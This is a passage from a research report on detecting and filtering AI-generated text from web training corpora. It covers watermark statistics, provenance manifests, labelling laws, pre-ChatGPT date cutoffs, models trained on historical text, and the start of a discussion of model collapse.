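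A strong watermark could meet much stricter cutoffs. A text with 70% green tokens reaches z = 3.1 on average at about 60 tokens and z = 6.9 at about 300, so roughly half of marked pages of those lengths would score lower. The marks that companies use are weaker. If the scores in Nemecek and colleagues' test followed a normal curve, raising the cutoff from a 1% false-positive rate to z = 3.4 would reduce detection at 400 tokens from 56–59% to a little under 20%. This is a rough estimate, and the drop would be smaller with a better detector.

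#### One fixed key

These calculations assume that the advertised false-positive rate is correct. For many schemes the rate holds only on average over all possible keys, but a provider uses the same key on everything. If that key puts common nouns on the green list after "the", ordinary English will contain too many green tokens, and the detector will flag too many human-written pages.

Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 random keys for each watermark on up to 10,000 unmarked texts from each of 12 collections. They aimed for a 1% false-positive rate and counted a key as bad if its rate exceeded 1.5%. For the original green-list scheme, as many as 14.7% of keys were bad on a single collection. For textGrain, which they had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report, the highest figure was 4.5%. Schemes that hash four preceding tokens instead of one have fewer bad keys, because any given sequence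 of four is rare. They still have trouble with text that many documents share, such as licence notices and page templates, which are common on the web.

The trained SynthID-Text detector has no theoretical false-positive rate, so a tester must set its cutoff using a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues set it on pages from C4. That cutoff worked well on other C4 pages but performed badly on Python code with every key, flagging more than a third of the files on average across keys. On FineWeb pages, the detector became less reliable as the sample and test pages grew further apart in year. Dao and colleagues suspect that Google uses this kind of detector but could not confirm it.

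A key holder could use old crawls to set the cutoff, because pages from 2021 cannot carry any of these marks. Visokay and colleagues used old crawls to measure Open Pangram's errors. But pages from 2021 would be five years older than the newest pages, and the FineWeb results suggest that such a gap matters.

Watermarks with a theoretical false-positive rate allow a simpler correction: requiring stronger evidence before flagging a text. To aim for a 1% false-positive rate overall, Dao and colleagues run the test at 0.0025%. If the average key wrongly flags 0.0025% of texts, no more than 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average would be higher. With this cutoff, none of the keys they tested was bad. Detection on 1,000-token passages fell only from 99.8% to 99.3% for green lists and did not change for textGrain, but it fell more on shorter passages. The correction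 is not available for the trained SynthID-Text detector.

### Text that would stay unmarked

The most serious limit at present is that much synthetic text was published before its providers began watermarking. About a quarter of crawlable pages were already synthetic in August 2026, when Anthropic had only just begun marking Claude's output. OpenAI did not begin until October, so even a crawler with every detection key could have recognised little in the August snapshot besides Gemini's text. New snapshots will keep including the unmarked pages for as long as they stay online, though their share should fall as marked text accumulates.

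Open-weight models are harder to cover because their users run the sampling program themselves and can leave the watermark out. One solution is to build the watermark into the model's weights, so that it appears however the user samples. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that a model can learn to produce watermarked text on its own, but that the ability fades if someone later fine-tunes the model on normal text. Some text from commercial models will also lack a watermark, because OpenAI lets its API customers decide whether to use one, and those customers include businesses that generate pages in bulk.

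Many web pages are also too short for a strong watermark. Visokay and colleagues' survey set a minimum length of 500 characters, which is only a little over 100 tokens. The EU code asks providers to mark only text of more than 200 tokens, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. Predictable (low-entropy) text carries a weaker mark at any length. Anthropic gives the example of the phrase "Isaac Newton's Principia", where only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark key has no choice to influence. Lists of specifications and code offer few such choices, and opening hours offer almost none.

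Editing after generation weakens the mark further. Light changes usually leave some of it in place, while a thorough rewrite or a translation with another tool removes it. Even copying marked text into a longer page dilutes the signal. A marked passage of 250 tokens with 70% green tokens has a z of 6.3, but adding 750 tokens of human writing lowers the z for the whole page to 3.2. A crawler could avoid the dilution by testing each passage separately, but it would then run more tests and need a stricter cutoff.

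Where a watermark survives, it matches this report's definition of synthetic text fairly well. When Claude proofreads a human article, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and the few corrections rarely produce a detectable signal. A translation by Claude does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word.

### Finding the trace after training

A watermark can also reveal that a model has already trained on synthetic text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander and colleagues showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the watermark, which they call radioactivity. If green tokens are unusually common in the training data, the new model becomes slightly more likely to predict them, even without the key.

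The experiments fine-tuned models on data that contained different amounts of watermarked text, then looked for the trace with a test much like the one for a single page. When the tester can run the suspect model directly, the procedure is as follows:

1. Feed text into the model and record which token it predicts at each position.
2. Use the key to check whether each predicted token is green, given the tokens before it.
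3. Count each combination of context and token only once, so that repeated phrases do not inflate the result.
4. Compare the number of green predictions with the number expected by chance.

Even a very weak trace can be detected, because the tester can collect as many predictions as needed. If a model predicts green tokens 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, a 500-token sample shows nothing unusual, but 360,000 distinct predictions give a z-score of 6. Sander and colleagues detected training on watermarked text with a p-value below 0.00001 when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Without a watermark, they found it difficult to tell whether a model had trained on another model's output in realistic conditions.

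The problem with fixed keys applies here too. A model trained only on human English will predict green tokens slightly too often if the key happens to favour common phrases, and with 360,000 predictions even a small bias would look significant. Running the same test with many keys that no provider has used would show how large a z-score can arise without contamination.

Later schemes appear to leave similar traces. TextSeal, which builds on Aaronson's method, passes a detectable signal to a student model trained on watermarked text. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) uses watermarks to help authors prove that a developer trained on their work. The author makes several watermarked rephrasings of a text, each with its own key, publishes one and keeps the rest private. If the published version is consistently more predictable to a model than the private ones, the model probably trained on it.

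Radioactivity is less certain to show up after pretraining on a web crawl. Sander and colleagues' 5% result comes from fine-tuning, where the marked text is among the last things the model learns from. In a web corpus, each provider's marked text would make up a smaller share, mixed with other providers' marked text and a great deal of unmarked text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that models need many more examples to learn watermarks that barely distort the text, the kind providers prefer.

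The test also needs the keys used for page-level detection. Google could check whether an open-weight model had trained on Gemini's output, but that model's developer could not run the check before releasing it. A positive result would come too late to filter the corpus and would not show which pages caused it.

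## Could labels, signatures and source records do the job?

Unlike watermarks, provenance records usually sit beside the text, where anyone can read them without a key. A corpus builder could use them to drop pages labeled as machine-generated. It could also keep only pages from sources where people do the writing.

### Signed manifests

The main technical standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft. Under its *Content Credentials* specification, a program that creates or edits a file records statements about it, called assertions. One assertion might be that an AI model generated the file. The program wraps the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with the signer's credential. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest, which also holds a hash, a short number calculated from the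 exact content of the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the signer issued this manifest for this exact content, and nobody has altered either since.

A manifest with a valid signature can still contain false assertions. If the owner of the gardening site pastes in a chatbot's article on orchids and signs a manifest naming herself as the author, the manifest will pass every check. A camera can sign a photograph when it is taken, but a keyboard registers the same keystrokes whether the typist is composing a sentence or copying it from a chatbot. Manifests are better suited to marking machine text than human text, because an AI company has little to gain from falsely labelling text as its own model's output.

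C2PA began with images and video, which have room for a manifest inside the file. Version 2.4 of the standard offers three ways to attach one to text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, an open-source library. A web page carries the manifest in its code or in a separate file that the code links to. Source code and Markdown carry it in a comment block, and plain text carries it in invisible characters.

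These characters are variation selectors, which normally follow another character and choose between versions of its shape. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each value of a byte, so a manifest of 3,000 bytes would add 3,000 invisible characters to an article, about as many characters as 500 English words. Constable and Hadley (2026) object in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that this use breaks the Unicode standard's rules for variation selectors. Unicode's reviewers responded to an earlier proposal for two control characters to declare AI text by saying that such information belongs in markup and that hidden characters can disrupt search and display. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's placement makes such disruption unlikely. The documentation for *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another library, repeats the specification's advice to use invisible characters only where no other method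 is feasible.

Each placement fares differently when someone copies the text or a corpus pipeline extracts it.

| Where the manifest sits | A reader copies the article to another site | A pipeline extracts the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Code of a web page | Lost | Lost with the rest of the code |
| Comment block | Lost, unless the reader copies the source file | Lost from web pages, kept in code files |
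| Invisible characters | Kept if the selection includes them | Kept, unless the pipeline strips them |
| Separate repository | Stays in the repository, but something must link the copy to it | The same |

Even where the invisible characters survive, the hash stops matching if someone changes a word or copies only part of the article. A crawler could still treat the broken manifest as a hint, though not as proof. If a pipeline keeps the characters without decoding them, the model trains on thousands of meaningless tokens.

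A developer who wants to use manifests has to read them from the raw page before extraction and store the result alongside the text. This is possible with Common Crawl, which archives the raw pages. If one site publishes a labelled article and another republishes it without the label, deduplication may keep the unlabelled copy, so the developer would need to apply the label to every copy before choosing which to keep.

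### Which laws require a mark on text?

The EU has the broadest rules. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark generated text in a machine-readable format and make it detectable. The duty began on 2 August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and gave providers until 2 December to comply for systems already on the market. Violations can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

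Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change style, structure and meaning. Text that has only had its grammar corrected does not, which fits the definition of synthetic text used here. But the guidelines also exempt translations, source code and very short strings. Text generated before 2 August 2026 does not have to be marked retroactively.

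A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply. The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed it by 18 November, and that 103 of them had signed the part for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The code normally calls for two kinds of mark, signed metadata and a watermark, but it accepts one for free-form text because such text cannot carry metadata (PLMJ, *Code of Conduct on the transparency of AI-generated content*, 2026). Keeping logs of output is not enough by itself, so in practice providers must watermark ordinary prose. The code restricts detection of text watermarks to specialists, although the Commission's guidelines call for detection to be available to anyone exposed to the content.

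Access to detectors may improve in 2027. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reports that signatories must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can either use a shared standard that routes each query to the right detector or mark the content with a publicly readable signpost showing which detector to use. A corpus builder could drop any page with a signpost without running the detector. It is unclear where a signpost could go in text that cannot carry metadata.

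Article 50(4) separately requires publishers to visibly label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. No label is required if a person has reviewed the substance of the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule doesn't cover novels or most advertisements and product descriptions, so it misses much of the commercial writing in which synthetic text is most common. The labels that do appear should mark text that nobody checked, the kind a developer would most want to remove.

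These labels are meant for human readers. They go near the headline or at the start of the publication, according to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*. Publishers may use an official EU icon, and the Commission encourages but does not require them to add a machine-readable text description, according to Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). A text extractor discards the icon along with other images. A developer could search the raw page for the icon's file name or description, but would miss publishers who use their own labels.

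China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued labelling measures that have applied since 1 September 2025. Chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice at the beginning, end or middle of the text they generate. A companion national standard requires the notice to combine a term for AI with a term for generation or synthesis. This is the easiest label for a crawler to find, because it is a few predictable words in the text itself. But users can delete it before publishing, and providers may omit it at a user's request if they keep a log for at least six months. Providers must also put a label in the metadata of generated files. Platforms check uploaded files for this label and add a visible notice when they find it, but text pasted into a web page doesn't carry the metadata.

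California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. A 2025 amendment postponed its disclosure rules to August 2026.

| Rule | Text it covers | Form of the mark | Could a crawler read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, providers | Most generated or heavily rewritten prose | In practice a watermark | Only with the provider's detector |
| EU, publishers | Unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Visible icon or wording | Sometimes, from the raw page |
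| China, visible label | Output of chatbots and writing tools | Set terms in the text | Yes, if nobody has removed them |
| China, metadata label | Generated files | Fields in the file's metadata | In documents, rarely on web pages |
| California | None | None | No |

### Choosing text by its source

A developer that knows which sources to trust can filter text without waiting for labels, most simply by using a list of domains to keep or block. Favouring university and government sites would reduce the amount of synthetic text but not eliminate it. Lists also go out of date. A trusted domain can change hands while keeping its name and incoming links, and an outdated list would then admit whatever the new owner publishes. In 2024 *Wired* reported that a new owner had bought the domain of The Hairpin, a well-regarded American blog that had closed, and filled it with AI-generated articles.

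Trustworthy sites are also becoming harder to crawl. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that terms of service now restrict crawling for 45% of the text in C4, and notes that outright blocking is most common among the best sources. Developers can buy access instead, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it licensed part of the Associated Press's archive. An archive comes with dates and bylines, and a contract could require the publisher to declare any use of AI.

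Without such a clause, a respected name is a weak guarantee that a person wrote the text. The 2025 study of American newspapers that compared Pangram with GPTZero also estimated that about 9% of new articles were partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers read 100 of the flagged articles and found a disclosure of AI use in only five. A developer can still infer from a newspaper's name that somebody is answerable for errors, and perhaps that an editor read the article, but not whether a person or a model wrote it.

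#### Common Corpus

Langlais and colleagues built Common Corpus from material that is out of copyright or under an open licence. It holds about 2 trillion tokens in six collections: government documents, cultural heritage, science, code, a few websites, and facts from the database Wikidata. Most entries record the text's source and licence. Less than 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb, an ordinary web crawl, also appear in Common Corpus.

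The collections differ in how well they exclude synthetic text. The cultural heritage collection consists of books and periodicals that are at least 80 years old, so no language model can have written the originals. The science collection includes recent papers based on their licence, which does not show whether the researchers drafted them with a chatbot.

Scanning had left many of the old books full of misread letters, so the team corrected text with OCRonos, a tool based on Meta's Llama 3 language model. OCRonos rarely changes words that are already right, but it can rewrite text on badly damaged pages. Some passages from nineteenth-century books may therefore be partly synthetic by the definition used here. A developer who wanted to avoid this would need to know which pages OCRonos had processed, which a book's date and source do not show.

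Size is the other limit. Common Corpus is about a third as large as Olmo 3's corpus and a twelfth as large as the one used to train Reflection's Beam model, and Langlais and colleagues consider it big enough only for small models. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model scored 79.7% on a multilingual grammar test, almost the same as the 79.9% scored by Google's similar-sized Gemma 3. On two tests of everyday reasoning, it scored 53% and 54%, while Gemma scored 59% on both and guessing would give 50%. The models differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the choice of sources.

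#### Platforms with rules on AI text

Some platforms restrict what contributors may submit, and Wikipedia is the most important of these for training corpora. In August 2025 editors of the English edition agreed that administrators could immediately delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed chatbot output, such as a reply addressed to the user or references to works that do not exist. In March 2026 they banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Contributors may still use a model to make basic corrections to their own writing, and to translate articles from other editions if they check the translation.

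A ban of this kind reduces synthetic text but cannot exclude it. Volunteers enforce the rule by recognising machine writing, so they face the same difficulty as any detector, and a careful user first removes the obvious signs they look for. Before the ban, Creston Brooks and colleagues ran detectors on English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 and flagged over 5% of them, at a cutoff that flagged 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The exception for translation also admits text that this report counts as synthetic.

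Unlike most of the web, Wikipedia stores every version of every article, with the time and the account responsible. A developer can use an earlier version or leave out contributions from accounts that editors have caught posting chatbot text.

### Why a missing label proves little

Labels can identify synthetic text for removal, but a missing label is only weak evidence that a person wrote the page. Suppose that labels never appear on human pages. The table shows what remains of 1,000 English pages from August 2026, 328 of them synthetic, after a developer deletes every labelled page.

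| Share of synthetic pages with a readable label | Pages deleted | Synthetic share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 30.5% |
| 50% | 164 | 19.6% |
| 90% | 295 | 4.7% |

If 10% of synthetic pages were labelled, the chance that an unlabelled page is human would rise only from 67.2% to 69.5%. About 71% of synthetic pages would need labels for filtering by label to leave as small a synthetic share as Open Pangram does, though it would do so without deleting any human pages. Current rules are unlikely to produce anywhere near that many labels, since they exempt older text, and a crawler cannot read the watermarks that most new text would carry. Publishers that take the law seriously are the most likely to label their pages, so content farms would mostly stay in the corpus.

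Certifying human text avoids this problem in principle, because a developer could exclude everything without a certificate. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has offered a "Human Authored" mark for books since 2025. Authors declare that they wrote the text themselves, apart from minor uses of AI such as spell-checking, and sign a licence agreement that gives the Guild some recourse against false claims. The mark depends on the author's word, and if developers began to pay more for certified text, authors would have more reason to lie. The mark also covers far too few works to supply a pretraining corpus.

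Sampling is a cheaper way to check a source's reliability. At the price He and Govindan estimated for Pangram's commercial detector, scoring 2,000 random pages from an archive would cost roughly $134. If the detector flagged 6% of them, the sampling error would be about plus or minus one percentage point. A developer could repeat the test each year and drop or renegotiate with any source whose flagged share had risen.

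## Does keeping only text from before ChatGPT solve the problem?

A developer can avoid nearly all synthetic text without a detector by training only on copies of pages archived before a chosen date. If Common Crawl captured an article in 2019, no later model can have written that copy. Pangram's commercial detector flagged only two of the 20,100 old pages that Visokay and colleagues checked. Allowing for sampling error and synthetic text the detector missed, the synthetic share of crawls from 2019 to 2021 was probably below 0.05%. Visokay and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate a share between 0.8% and 4.9% in 2019, depending on how central the sites are. But OpenAI did not release GPT-2 until that year, so most of this is probably detector error that their model did not remove. Filtering English pages from August 2026 with Open Pangram would leave 12.3%.

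People often compare old web text with low-background steel. Nuclear explosions from 1945 onwards put radioactive particles into the air, and steelmaking uses a lot of air, so later steel was slightly radioactive. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older steel, some of it from sunken warships. The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald applied the idea to training data five days after ChatGPT's release, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025). The comparison is a little too hopeful, because radiation in the air fell after the 1963 test ban treaty and new steel is now clean enough for most uses, whereas the synthetic share of the web is still rising.

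Common Crawl still offers its old snapshots, so anyone can build a corpus from them. G-reen published *cc-2021-raw*, a set of English documents from a single late-2021 snapshot, as a collection of human writing. The DCLM corpus comes from a far larger pool. Li and colleagues gathered all Common Crawl data from before 2023, 200 billion documents containing 240 trillion tokens, and filtered it down to 3.8 trillion tokens. Their cutoff falls a month after ChatGPT's release, so a little chatbot text could have got in. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), DCLM supplied 3.71 trillion of the roughly 3.9 trillion pretraining tokens for the open model OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

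### Capture dates and publication dates

The archive records when it captured a page, and that date applies to the exact text it stored. A publication date is whatever date the site gives, and only 10% to 15% of the pages Pew Research Center sampled had one in their code.

Suppose the orchid article was published in May 2015 and Common Crawl captured it in 2016. In 2025 the site's owner has a chatbot rewrite it to attract more visitors but leaves the date unchanged, and Common Crawl captures the new version in 2026. Both copies are dated 2015, so a filter on publication dates keeps both. A deduplication step that prefers the latest copy, as Olmo 3's does, could then discard the human-written one. A filter on capture dates keeps only the 2016 copy.

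Something similar happened to The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a blog that AOL closed in 2015. Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024) reports that a company bought the domain in 2024 without the old articles, and said it had "meticulously" rewritten them from copies in the Internet Archive. The company did not say on the site whether it had used AI, but 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* describes the tool as an AI summarizer. The journalist Adam Engst found thousands of articles going back to 2004, including one from 2014 that now had an invented author. Engst suspects that the company put the rewritten articles at their original addresses, according to *The Unofficial Apple AI Weblog* (2024). A developer who checks that an address existed before 2022 therefore still has to take the training text from the old capture, not the current page.

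It is hard to say how many pages change in this way, but a test of Google's date filter gives some idea. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for material on 393 forecasting questions, limiting the results to pages from before a cutoff date. A language model checked 38,879 of the results and found information from after the cutoff date in 33.2%. The rate was about 46% for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022 and 27% for cutoffs in 2025, probably because older pages had had more time to change. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a similar example, an article dated January 2024 that reports the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October.

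These rates probably overstate the problem for the web as a whole, since pages about current events change more often than most. Some of the later information was in lists of related articles, which a good text extractor would remove. A new fact shows only that the page was updated, and a person may have written the new text.

### Old domains with new text

A domain's age is no better evidence that people wrote its text. In Bing's search results, He and Govindan found 2,470 sites dominated by generated text, and 67.6% of them had a page in the Internet Archive from before 2023.

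About a third of these older sites seem to have come back from disuse. Before ChatGPT, 326 of the 1,669 had fewer than five archived addresses and appeared unused or parked. Another 229 had five or more, but no captures between 2020 and 2022. CGS.org, for example, belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

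Most of the others were already active and then changed how they produced text. He and Govindan compared old and new pages from 883 of them. Their detector flagged 5.4% of the pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of those from after. These sites also seem to have started publishing faster. Among sites with regular captures before ChatGPT, the typical generated site had 2.3 times as many newly archived addresses afterwards, compared with 0.7 times as many for the typical other site. Captures of these sites from before the change are still usable.

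### What a cutoff still lets in

Machines were producing web text long before ChatGPT. Free machine translation has been online since 1997. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, looked for machine-translated text in 32 Common Crawl snapshots from December 2017 to February 2020. They matched sentences that were translations of each other across 90 languages. About 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had at least one match, but these figures include originals as well as translations.

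Of the matched sentences, 57.1% existed in three or more languages. Translations that existed in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than those in only two, which suggests that they were machine-translated. Such sentences were especially common in languages with little web text, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of the web in those languages. In English, however, the widely translated sentences that they looked up mostly came from shallow articles written in English, probably to earn advertising money, with no sign of translation from another language. A cutoff therefore protects an English corpus much better than one in a less common language, where a developer would also need to remove translated text. Thompson and colleagues suggest using the number of languages a sentence appears in as a warning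 sign.

Old crawls also contain template spam, such as pages that differ only in the name of a town or product. Quality filters already look for this kind of repetition. The crawls contain text from GPT-2 and GPT-3 too, though there was very little of it by the end of 2021. Businesses were using GPT-3 to write marketing copy in 2022, so a cutoff at the end of 2021 is safer than one just before ChatGPT's release.

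### What a cutoff costs

A cutoff also removes human writing. An article from 2010 that Common Crawl first captured in 2024 would be excluded, because nothing in the archive proves its age. So would everything people have written since the cutoff, including news, research and documentation for new programming libraries. A model trained in December 2026 on text from before December 2022 would already be four years out of date.

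Older experiments suggest that this gap is hard to close later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on language models trained on Polish text from before 1918, reviews earlier work and reports that models do worse on text written after their training period, and that making them larger does not solve the problem by itself. In 2022 Luu and colleagues measured the effect on eight tasks and found that further pretraining on newer text recovered only part of the loss.

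Leaving out newer text hardly lowers scores on standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens of their pre-2023 data, and it scored 64% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Llama 3 8B scored 66% after training with 6.6 times as much computation. This shows that old web text can produce a strong general model, but MMLU dates from 2020, so it doesn't test what a model knows about later years.

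Keeping only pre-2023 text discards a moderate share of the raw text collected so far. The pre-2023 pool held 200 billion documents, and the snapshots up to the end of 2024 that Olmo 3's developers used held 252.6 billion, so a cutoff would have removed about a fifth of their starting material. If later snapshots were about as large as the one from November 2026, a cutoff would now remove around a third. The loss of distinct text is probably smaller, because the crawler often captures the same pages again.

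Good, distinct text is much scarcer than raw text. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) estimates that the indexed web held about 510 trillion tokens in 2024, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. But *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimates that only about 1.0 trillion of DCLM's 3.8 trillion tokens are unique. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of web text from snapshots up to mid-2024. Most of those snapshots predate 2023, so looser filtering and better deduplication probably explain more of the difference than the later snapshots do. Both corpora are far smaller than the 23.8 trillion tokens used for Reflection's Beam model, so a developer working at that scale would have to repeat web text or find other sources even without a date cutoff.

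### Models trained only on historical text

Some researchers have set the cutoff much earlier. Economists and historians want models trained only on text from before a chosen date, because a model trained on accounts of a financial crash can't be used to test fairly whether anyone could have predicted it. *Wieszcz-XIX* lists several such model families, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

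Two of the largest models trained only on old text are TypewriterLM and talkie. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo and colleagues compared both with two models trained on modern text. The tests below are school science questions (ARC-Easy) and questions about how an everyday description continues (HellaSwag). Guessing would score about 25% on each.

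| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

Talkie needed more than eight times as many parameters to do about as well as GPT-2 XL. Part of the gap with modern models comes from the tests. Levine and colleagues trained a second model on FineWeb with the same design and amount of computation, and removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead over Talkie. Scanning errors also matter. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on machine-read scans achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Old web pages don't have scanning errors,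 so the historical models are a poor guide to how a 2021 cutoff would affect ability.

Changes in language can affect a model's score. When Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A gap of a few years between the training text and current language should matter far less, but it will grow if a developer keeps using the same cutoff.

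Later information got into both models. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM gave correct information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced these two answers to library records that date a journal by the year it began, so the filter let through volumes published decades later. Levine and colleagues also warn of modern introductions and footnotes in old books. In Luo and colleagues' test, TypewriterLM showed knowledge of no more than 0.6% of the later events, but it also showed knowledge of only about a fifth of the events from before its cutoff, so the test probably misses some leaks. A web archive avoids the problem with library records because the crawler dates each copy, but the problem returns if a developer adds books or journals to an old crawl.

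Later training can also reintroduce synthetic text. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues took nearly all of their example answers from old documents, which limits Claude's influence, though Claude wrote some of the questions.

### Adding recent text from vetted sources

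A developer could use old captures for most of the corpus and add recent text from a few chosen sources, such as licensed news archives, official software documentation and research papers. Suppose recent text makes up a fifth of the corpus and the older part has practically no synthetic text. The table uses the rates given earlier for English pages and American newspapers, and treats shares of pages as shares of text.

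| Source of the recent fifth | Synthetic share of that fifth | Synthetic share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 crawl, unfiltered | 32.8% | 6.6% |
| The same crawl, filtered with Open Pangram | 12.3% | 2.5% |
| American newspapers, 2025 | about 9% | 1.8% |

Even the unfiltered option has about half as much synthetic text as a recent crawl filtered with Open Pangram. Choosing better sources or running a detector on the recent fifth reduces the share further, and a commercial detector costs less because there is much less text to check.

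This mixture would suit many developers better than a strict cutoff, but it has two weaknesses. News, papers and manuals contain little casual writing, so the model would learn about recent events but little about how everyday language has changed since 2021. The synthetic share is also uneven. It is low on average, but 9% or more in the recent fifth in these examples, and anything the model learns about a subject that arose after the cutoff comes from that fifth. Chatbots are one such subject, because most writing about them has appeared since 2022.

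## Does unfiltered synthetic text make the next model less capable?

Every way of keeping synthetic text out of a corpus uses computing time, deletes human pages by mistake, or leaves out years of recent writing. Excluding synthetic text is therefore worthwhile only if the text does harm. Researchers have mostly studied whether it makes models less capable, and above all model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output lose rare content and then accuracy.

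### A shrinking bell curve

Suppose a researcher measures the heights of n people and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) by calculating their mean and their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The researcher then throws the measurements away, draws n artificial heights from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and carries on in the same way. If the current curve has variance σ², then

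expected variance of the next curve = (1 − 1/n) × σ²

The variance shrinks because the researcher measures distances from the sample's own mean, which is always at least as close to the sampled heights as the true mean is. After k rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)^k times the original. With 100 heights per round, it falls by 1% after the first round, 63% after 100 rounds and more than 99% after 500. As it falls, very tall and very short people disappear from the data first.

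Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the bias in the variance estimate, so the expected variance stays constant. Individual runs still collapse because random falls and rises don't cancel out. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still tends to zero, over a number of rounds roughly proportional to n. The average over all runs stays constant only because a few runs end with a very large variance.

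They also study a simple model of text, in which each round draws a new corpus of the same size from the word frequencies of the previous one. A word that occurred m times in the original corpus survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/k).

| Occurrences in the original corpus | Minimum chance of survival after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
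| 10 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

Rare words could be forgotten immediately, while words that occur thousands of times are safe for any practical planning period. Suresh and colleagues conclude that forgetting is slow when samples are large, at least in models this simple and with nearly ideal fitting.

Real language models also make errors that a larger sample doesn't remove. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes two such errors. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit that the model allows. Both can build up over generations, as sampling error does.

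### The experiment in *Nature*

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data", published in *Nature*, made model collapse widely known. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare content, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data and is usually much less varied.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the articles and had it predict the next 64. The predictions formed a training set the same size as the original for the next model, whose predictions were used to train the one after that.

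When later generations trained on none of the original articles, performance got worse over the generations. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Either way, the later models still predicted the articles much better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning. One prompt was about the builders of medieval church towers, and the fifth-generation model continued it with text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When each generation's training data included a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

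The set-up favoured collapse in two ways. The models generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so leaves out unusual wording. Chatbots normally sample more freely. And in the harsher version each generation's output completely replaced the data before it. The paper's general formula does allow for other mixtures:

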